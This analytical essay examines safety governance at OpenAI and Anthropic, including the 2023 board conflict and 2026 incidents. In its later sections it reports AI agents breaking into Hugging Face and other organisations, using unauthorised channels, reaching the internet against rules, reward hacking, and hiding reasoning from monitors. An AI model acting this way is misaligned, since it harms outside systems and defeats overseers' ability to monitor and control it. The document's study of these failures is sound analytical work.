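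At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement when it appeared. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, issue 86 of a Center for AI Safety newsletter. The signatories included people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up, such as Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. They agreed that Anthropic's words and conduct didn't match, but presumably disagreed about which it should change.

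The charge about pledges is accurate with regard to the promise to pause. However, the brief statement omits the costly precautions on Amodei's list, and Exame observed that it criticizes the company's position rather than testing its models. Some signatories also have commercial ties. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

CAIS argued in its newsletter that a reputation for safety protects Anthropic from criticism. It said safety organisations hesitate to criticise the company because they have close ties with it and hope for its money or jobs. CAIS exaggerated when it called Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's only funder, since Coefficient Giving and others also pay for safety research. But the founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, and the offering made that promise worth much more. If CAIS is right, safety statements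 attract potential critics as well as employees, and there is more private doubt about Anthropic than public opposition suggests. The statement shows that many people were nevertheless willing to criticise the company by name.

### Scoring many promises at once

Two studies scored many companies by fixed criteria, which avoids relying on hand-picked examples. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping eight promises made to the American government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was slightly more than half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

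A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, but the company may still have security measures. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of how they protect their models from thieves. The study therefore measures disclosure as much as conduct, and a secretive company that kept every promise would score badly.

In December 2025, the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety promises in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could evidently make much stronger promises. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps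 like pausing development. Several also measured their risks against those of competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on one measure of risk culture. This shows that they had written little about the subject, not that their staff were careless. A company whose engineers freely challenge the chief executive would get no credit for it unless its framework described the practice, while another could raise its score by adding a paragraph about speaking up. SaferAI's researchers acknowledged that documents may not reflect practice, that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement.

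A score also can't show how long a promise will last. Anthropic had the best-rated framework in December 2025 but removed its most demanding promise about two months later. A score doesn't count precautions that no document required, such as Anthropic withholding Mythos from the general public for months.

Regulators may make the problem worse by enforcing companies' written commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework. The fine is trivial next to Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but the law still gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework had no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

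To learn whether promises affect decisions, researchers would need to see what laboratories decided when keeping a promise was inconvenient, including any exceptions managers granted. In 1985, anyone scoring NASA on its documents would have given it credit for a launch restriction that its managers kept waiving.

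## The leadership conflict at OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

Outsiders seldom learn how leaders of a frontier laboratory behave in a conflict, but a lawsuit has revealed a good deal about OpenAI's leaders. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Six months later, both leaders of the company's main team for long-term safety research left, and one accused the company of neglecting safety. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued OpenAI in 2024. By the end of the trial in May 2026, many of the people involved in the dismissal had answered questions under oath.

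### The complaint about candour

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and the non-profit's board kept control when the company restructured in 2019 to raise money. Most directors were independent and owned no shares. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example.

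Former director Helen Toner later testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Tasha McCauley, also a former director, told the court that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She added that the board was hearing of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. If that was accurate, Altman's conduct had become part of the organisation's culture, but McCauley was passing on what others had told the directors.

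The most detailed accusations came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about it in October 2025, and a forum user later posted the released pages as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever said he had thought it appropriate to dismiss Altman, and that he had hidden the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

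Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her account of why Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had left earlier jobs, without checking either story. In the memo, he suggested people the directors might interview, but he knew of no interviews. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to those people himself, he replied that it hadn't occurred to him.

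The dispute was more complicated than a split between safety-minded directors and Altman. A few weeks earlier, Sutskever had at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic.

One accusation did concern safety procedure. The memo claimed that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to.

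*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified at the trial that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the panel, and that she believed this was untrue. But she described her criticism of him as "completely management related", according to a Verge article copied on TechYes.

Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

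### What the review and the trial settled

After Altman's return, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement had accurately given its reasons, and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

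OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't tell which accusations the lawyers investigated or believed. The finding that the directors honestly lost trust in Altman does not establish whether that loss of trust was justified. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, so they had some reason to want the deal to look sound. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

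WilmerHale's statement about product safety leaves room for concern about how OpenAI handled safety reviews. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, one red flag for the board was Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety panel had reviewed it. A director could consider that model harmless and still worry that the company had skipped a review without telling the board. Directors who can't rely on what they hear about safety reviews are badly placed to make safety decisions, even if no current product alarms them.

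Fortune (2026) reports that the trial jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. His suit was about OpenAI's non-profit mission, so even a verdict on the allegations might have revealed little about whether Altman misled his directors.

Several witnesses also had something to gain. Murati and Sutskever both run their own AI companies. But Sutskever still held about $7 billion of OpenAI shares, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, so criticizing OpenAI's chief executive went against at least one of his financial interests.

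### Five days in November

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The board made Murati interim chief executive, and she soon moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced a new subsidiary for Altman and Brockman and promised a job there to any OpenAI employee who wanted one.

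Over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The talks ended quickly. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, but the Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied this.

At one meeting, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that the situation at the time was not one of them. The disagreement was about how much the company's survival mattered, and investigating Altman's honesty could not have resolved it.

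In their letter, the staff quoted Toner's remark to criticize the board. They demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

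Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only Adam D'Angelo remained.

### Why almost everyone signed

Loyalty to Altman is the most obvious explanation for a letter that 97 per cent of the staff signed. They asked for him by name and said they were prepared to follow him to another company. He may also have encouraged them. McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

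But some people who wanted Altman back did not trust him. Murati said he was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had spent months documenting what he considered Altman's lies. So an employee's signature is poor evidence of what they thought of Altman's character.

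Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). After he returned, the sale was set to continue (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). The timing fits a financial motive, but it does not show how many people the sale influenced. Sutskever said he had not been concerned about losing his own shares.

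Employees could have had a financial motive for threatening to leave for Microsoft even though they might have lost those shares by leaving, because they would not have to leave if the threat worked. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that, according to employees, few had really wanted to work for Microsoft and some had felt pressure to sign.

Fear that the company would collapse could have persuaded someone to sign the letter who cared about neither Altman nor the sale. Murati thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever called his change of sides a "Hail Mary" to prevent the company's destruction, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). The staff partly created the danger themselves, as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect others to. An employee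 who thought that hundreds of colleagues would leave had a good reason to join them, and each new signature made it more believable that the rest would go. An early report by Brian Fung of CNN counted more than 500 signatories, so a couple of hundred more joined within the day. Some of them may have signed later only because they heard about the letter later.

The board made all of this worse by explaining so little. Employees complained in their letter that it had not given enough evidence for its charge against Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the public statement "just didn't sort of suffice" for a partner and investor, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*. Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Publishing the memo might have won over some employees, but it would not have persuaded everyone, since Murati had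 supplied most of its evidence and still wanted Altman back.

Toner gave a further explanation on a podcast in May 2024, saying that many employees were afraid to oppose Altman and believed the company would end unless he returned immediately. She had an obvious interest in an explanation other than the board's unpopularity, but the section of Sutskever's memo on "subtle retaliation" against Murati shows that the fear of opposing him existed before his dismissal.

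A single employee could have had all of these motives. The 23 people who did not sign are too few for a useful comparison, and some may have been away. The order in which people signed would be more informative. If employees with the most shares to sell signed first, that would suggest a financial motive, while a rush to sign after each new report of departures would suggest fear of collapse. Data on new recruits with no shares to sell would be especially useful, but nobody has published a breakdown of this kind.

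### Superalignment and the 20 per cent promise

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team, which had four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the same four years. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, so the team could do much less without it.

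The promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million hours of chip time by July 2023. Read literally, the promise was worth a fifth of that, or 20 million hours spread over four years, an average of 5 million a year. If it meant a fifth of everything the company used, and use grew to 200 million hours a year, the researchers would be due 40 million hours in that year alone. On the literal reading, OpenAI could also provide very little at first and catch up later without breaking its promise.

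Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. About half a dozen people who had worked on the team or alongside it said that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. A source also told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised amount. If these accounts are right, the wording explains only part of the shortfall, because a company that intended to catch up later would have had little reason to refuse small requests. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not publish figures that would confirm or refute their accounts.

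Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. He later testified that he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he did not cite the computing dispute. Leike resigned at the same time and explained why on X on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month.

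Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it. He and Brockman then published a longer response, promising rigorous testing and saying they would accept later releases if a model took longer to reach their safety standard. Neither reply disputed Leike's statement about computing power. In August, Altman described the 20 per cent as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement gives his interpretation some support, because it had said that other teams would contribute. But it had assigned the computing power to controlling superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could also include making ChatGPT refuse harmful requests.

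OpenAI disbanded the team that May and moved its work into other research groups. That autumn it also dissolved AGI Readiness, the team of Rosie Campbell, a safety employee. (The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony dates the May closure to the end of 2024, probably because of the autumn one.) Campbell testified that OpenAI offered people on both teams the chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. When questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

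Leike knew better than almost anyone what his team had asked for and received. But research leaders nearly always want more computing power, and the success of ChatGPT had made chips scarce throughout OpenAI. The refusals could reflect indifference to safety or a shortage that affected every team. OpenAI could have shown which by publishing the share of requests it granted to safety researchers and to product teams. Even so, a fixed percentage should have protected the safety work from such a shortage.

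### Exit agreements

On the day Leike posted his criticism, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said these shares were about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

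Altman responded the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if someone declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, called it embarrassing, and said, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Altman therefore had the chance to know about these powers, but he may have signed the documents without reading them closely. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, apologised and said that staff had noticed the problem about a month before.

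Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the ban on criticising the company. The ban remained for those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them.

*Is OpenAI OK?*, a critical essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that the episode still damaged employees' willingness to speak. Gwern suggests that even people who believed Altman might wonder whether another lawyer would retaliate against them later. He also claims that in July 2025 OpenAI still had the power to stop people selling their shares, which would make the shares worth much less to them. The essay is opinion and offers no survey of staff, but the incentive it describes is real. People in other workplaces also keep quiet for fear of seeming troublesome, but OpenAI's staff had reason to fear losing a great deal of money as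 well.

The agreements also make earlier evidence about the company less reliable. Before May 2024, a journalist who found few former employees criticizing OpenAI could not tell whether the others were content or had signed an agreement. Any study that relied on former employees' public statements would have made OpenAI look better than they thought it was.

### Formal power and personal trust

The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without him. Employees could leave and take their knowledge with them, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and investors supported their demands. His position resembled charismatic authority to the extent that people followed him personally, but those who distrusted him and still wanted him back were responding to his importance to the company.

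This matters for safety decisions because OpenAI's later safety framework lets the board reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model. Directors who remember November 2023 might hesitate to use that power. Campbell was also concerned that the directors who joined after the dismissal had less experience of safety than those they replaced. Still, employees who threatened to resign over the loss of their chief executive might accept a three-month delay to a product. A board would probably be in a stronger position if it had told senior staff in advance what would lead it to stop a release, and gave specific reasons when it stopped one.

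The conflict does not show that OpenAI released a dangerous model or that the old board would have stopped one. The directors did not dismiss Altman to block a release. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo concerned whether he told the truth about a review, and the model may have been safe even if he lied. The Superalignment team's shortage of computing power probably slowed research on future systems, but nobody has connected it to a mistaken decision about a particular model.

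It is also impossible to separate the effects of Altman's character from those of the incentives around him in this case. His dismissal put an upcoming sale of employees' shares to investors in doubt, so employees had a financial reason to want him back, whether or not they trusted him. His critics attribute the broken promises to dishonesty, but a scrupulous chief executive with the same investors and too few chips might also have given those chips to ChatGPT. Distinguishing these explanations would require observing other leaders in the same position, or Altman under less pressure.

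Leike's move to Anthropic allows a small comparison, because he led similar research there under different leaders. If OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what share of the computing power he requested they had provided, outsiders could check whether they treated him differently. A difference might still have a financial explanation, since Anthropic had its own investors, customers and supply of chips.

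## Agent incidents and staff dissent in 2026

Musk's lawsuit revealed a good deal about how OpenAI's leaders treated each other, but OpenAI's reports on an incident in July 2026 reveal more about how staff respond when a model misbehaves. The company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Both companies wrote mainly about what the models did, but they gave enough dates and decisions to show who noticed the danger and how those people responded.

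### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and its same-day post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe five occasions when staff might have recognised the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI has described no response |
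| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders to an outage found that someone had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They shut the service down and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
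| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

About eight weeks passed between the first warning and the day OpenAI understood what had happened. Some employees knew important facts much earlier than the people who needed them. In June, responders worked out that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or see why the agents' messages mattered, so they treated the outage as a repairable security fault. The top NASA officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch also did not know about the argument over the O-rings.

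OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on the tests that went wrong. The company had chosen to concentrate on training runs and on models in use inside the company, which it considered the highest risks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later estimated that its improved monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

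OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and discovered that Hugging Face had already done so during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day, 21 July.

That was quick, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and would probably have traced it to OpenAI. A better test of openness is whether a company discloses an incident that no victim has announced. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

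OpenAI's two August documents differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), lawyers were involved in the response, and Alabama's attorney general had just sent OpenAI a subpoena. The company therefore had reason to choose its words carefully, though the difference may also be accidental.

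Nobody outside OpenAI has published an investigation of the decision to let the test continue in June. OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but it defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the version of their report that beSpacific reposted. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning, and could talk to staff. Their findings are good independent evidence about the agents, but OpenAI remains almost the only source on its own staff.

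OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff thought the test could continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concluded that the report exposed significant gaps in monitoring and governance. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the company's investigation.

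### What Anthropic missed

Anthropic did not notice its own incidents until it searched for them. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company explained that a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left some test machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found all three incidents by the following day. It notified the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

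The company had been monitoring some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July review covered 141,006 test runs, and only six involved a break-in. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47).

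Anthropic's explanation changed within a month. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It also listed differences from OpenAI's incidents, including that it had found its own through a "proactive review", although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted that review. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both operational security and two faults in the models. These were recklessness and motivated reasoning, as models had explained away signs that they were attacking real systems.

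Anthropic, a company known for safety, was preparing to sell shares, and its first explanation was the more flattering one. However, it wrote that account only days after finding the incidents, and even then it admitted that one model's behaviour fell short. It learned more in August, when the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test. The change in its explanation could reflect new evidence, early self-protection or both. Anthropic corrected itself in public. In October it reported further incidents, which it said had limited impact, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026).

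### Normalised danger or ordinary error?

Normalisation of deviance, in Vaughan's sense, requires a group to notice a danger and come to accept it, so missing a warning is not enough.

Of the decisions at OpenAI, the one on 27 June most resembles NASA's response to damaged O-rings, which had stopped causing alarm. Responders knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved, and they let the test continue. The purpose of the test may have made this easier, because agents that are supposed to attack computers don't look alarming when they do so.

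Similar misbehaviour was already familiar. OpenAI described reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its designers didn't intend, as a long-standing problem found in every current frontier model. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published a report about an earlier model that had spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted its results publicly, against instructions.

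But the case differs from *Challenger*. NASA's engineers and managers reviewed the same fault repeatedly for years, whereas OpenAI's warnings reached different people over eight weeks. There is no sign that the company relaxed a written limit to accommodate the agents. When responders found the takeover in July, they treated it as serious and fixed the parts of it they understood. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits these facts better than normalisation does.

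The June decision may also have been an ordinary mistake by people who see many false alarms. Suppose hacking tests produce 200 alerts a month, and only one is serious. An employee who never stops a test is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and will probably come to expect the next alert to be harmless. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many similar alerts its staff had closed that spring, and whether they closed the later ones on less evidence.

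The break-ins by Anthropic's models were mostly the result of ordinary error, since staff hadn't seen the danger and so couldn't have come to accept it. The evidence of normalisation at Anthropic comes from how it trained its models. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of those flags as false positives. When Anthropic stopped to check properly, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use. It suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its models' behaviour during the break-ins. Vaughan's account of normalisation includes both pressure to produce and repeated dismissal of warnings, although Anthropic found this problem itself and stopped to fix it.

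Both companies have since put more of the burden of proof on staff who want to dismiss a warning. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. At OpenAI, responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an employee who was unsure in June would have had to stop the test. OpenAI also said it was clarifying who may stop a run and who may restart it. The extra monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models, so future managers in a hurry will have a reason to reduce it.

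### Staff who objected

Some employees had publicly objected to the companies' direction before any of these incidents came to light. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies had quit in the space of a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and objected in *The New York Times* to its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what people had told the chatbot in confidence.

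The two departures are weak evidence of a shared problem, because Hitzig objected to a business model, while Sharma's letter was fairly general and covered dangers other than AI. Neither departure visibly changed a decision. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements, and later the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford explained that the signatories wanted a pause to be possible, though they did not want one yet.

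The letter was a mild form of dissent, since a chief executive signed it and it asked governments, rather than employers, to act. Staff took little risk by signing at a company whose leaders had also signed. The letter does show that worry about speed was common enough among staff for more than a thousand of them to express it under their own names.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

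If Coxon is right, hiring people who worry more about AI may do little to slow a company. Anthropic's staff had the attitude he found missing at OpenAI, yet he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He is one observer, and he probably knew his own teams much better than the rest of either company. But two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account. Marks also cited the summer's break-ins as evidence that companies still can't reliably make models behave as intended.

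David Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture more directly. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express. He resigned in October and published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Mint quotes his complaint that OpenAI's approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought people who had succeeded through extreme confidence would find it hard to show the humility the work now required.

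Robinson particularly objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those of aviation and nuclear power, and new research into whether models behave safely when nobody is watching. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The Hugging Face incident contradicts the claim that OpenAI keeps its models' capabilities within what it can safely manage, although the pauses support its claim that it stops when necessary.

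The events of early July resemble the habit Robinson described, since OpenAI repaired the fault it had found and resumed testing within two days. However, they aren't an example of iterative deployment, because the break-in happened during internal tests and its main cause was a model that OpenAI never intended to release. A company that launched products much more slowly could still have the same accident. Releasing models gradually can reveal harms that tests miss, so it is not always reckless, but it is hardest to defend when a first failure could be catastrophic.

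Mint also reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left and that the company had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The article includes these events among the upheavals in OpenAI's safety division, but it doesn't name the researchers or describe the information. The researchers may have leaked trade secrets, warned outsiders about a danger, or mishandled files, so the dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent. The dismissals could still make colleagues more reluctant to speak up, especially if they don't know what the three did.

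### The models that staff feared to release

On 24 November, Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees reportedly doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful new models. The sources described models that had learned to cheat to earn rewards, and some that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

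According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. A middle option was to keep the strongest models for internal use. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and feared they would put profit first.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. Anthropic was right about internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside the company, so a reviewer who votes only on public releases would have had no say.

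Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and they came from both companies. But Axios chose whom to approach and the sources chose to talk, so their number doesn't indicate how common their views are. Some may have wanted to influence an argument they were losing at work. Inc. Russia adds that outsiders can't assess the danger the sources described, since the models are secret. The Axios report is best treated as strong evidence that a serious argument was taking place inside both companies, but weaker evidence about which side was right.

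### What explains the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. If staff dissent, an incident, a law or commercial interest caused a pause, it should have begun before the pause.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid three days of training | Staff saw the model learning to cheat |
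| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Checks could not keep up with faulty tasks |
| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the break-in | Staff linked it to Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests | Reviewers found signs of unintended internet access |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest run on hold | The break-in, and a finding on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack |
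| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An internal model had obtained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, as Reuters reported |

Incidents and bad test results are the explanation that best fits this timing. In most cases, the company acted within days of learning about a specific fault and aimed its precautions at that fault. After the break-in, for example, OpenAI isolated its test systems and extended its monitoring. The cause of the September pause is slightly less clear, though both reported explanations involve misbehaving agents. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American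 government websites.

Public dissent explains the pauses less well. Nolan suggested that the companies paused training partly in response to growing concern among staff, including the July letter. But Fortune covered the letter on 29 July, after both companies had shut down the activities they considered most dangerous. The letter could still have influenced the longer pause in August, as could Altman, who said on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace development, according to Forkast. Coxon resigned 13 days before the September pause, but there is no known connection between the two. Robinson's essay and the Axios report came after every pause in the table.

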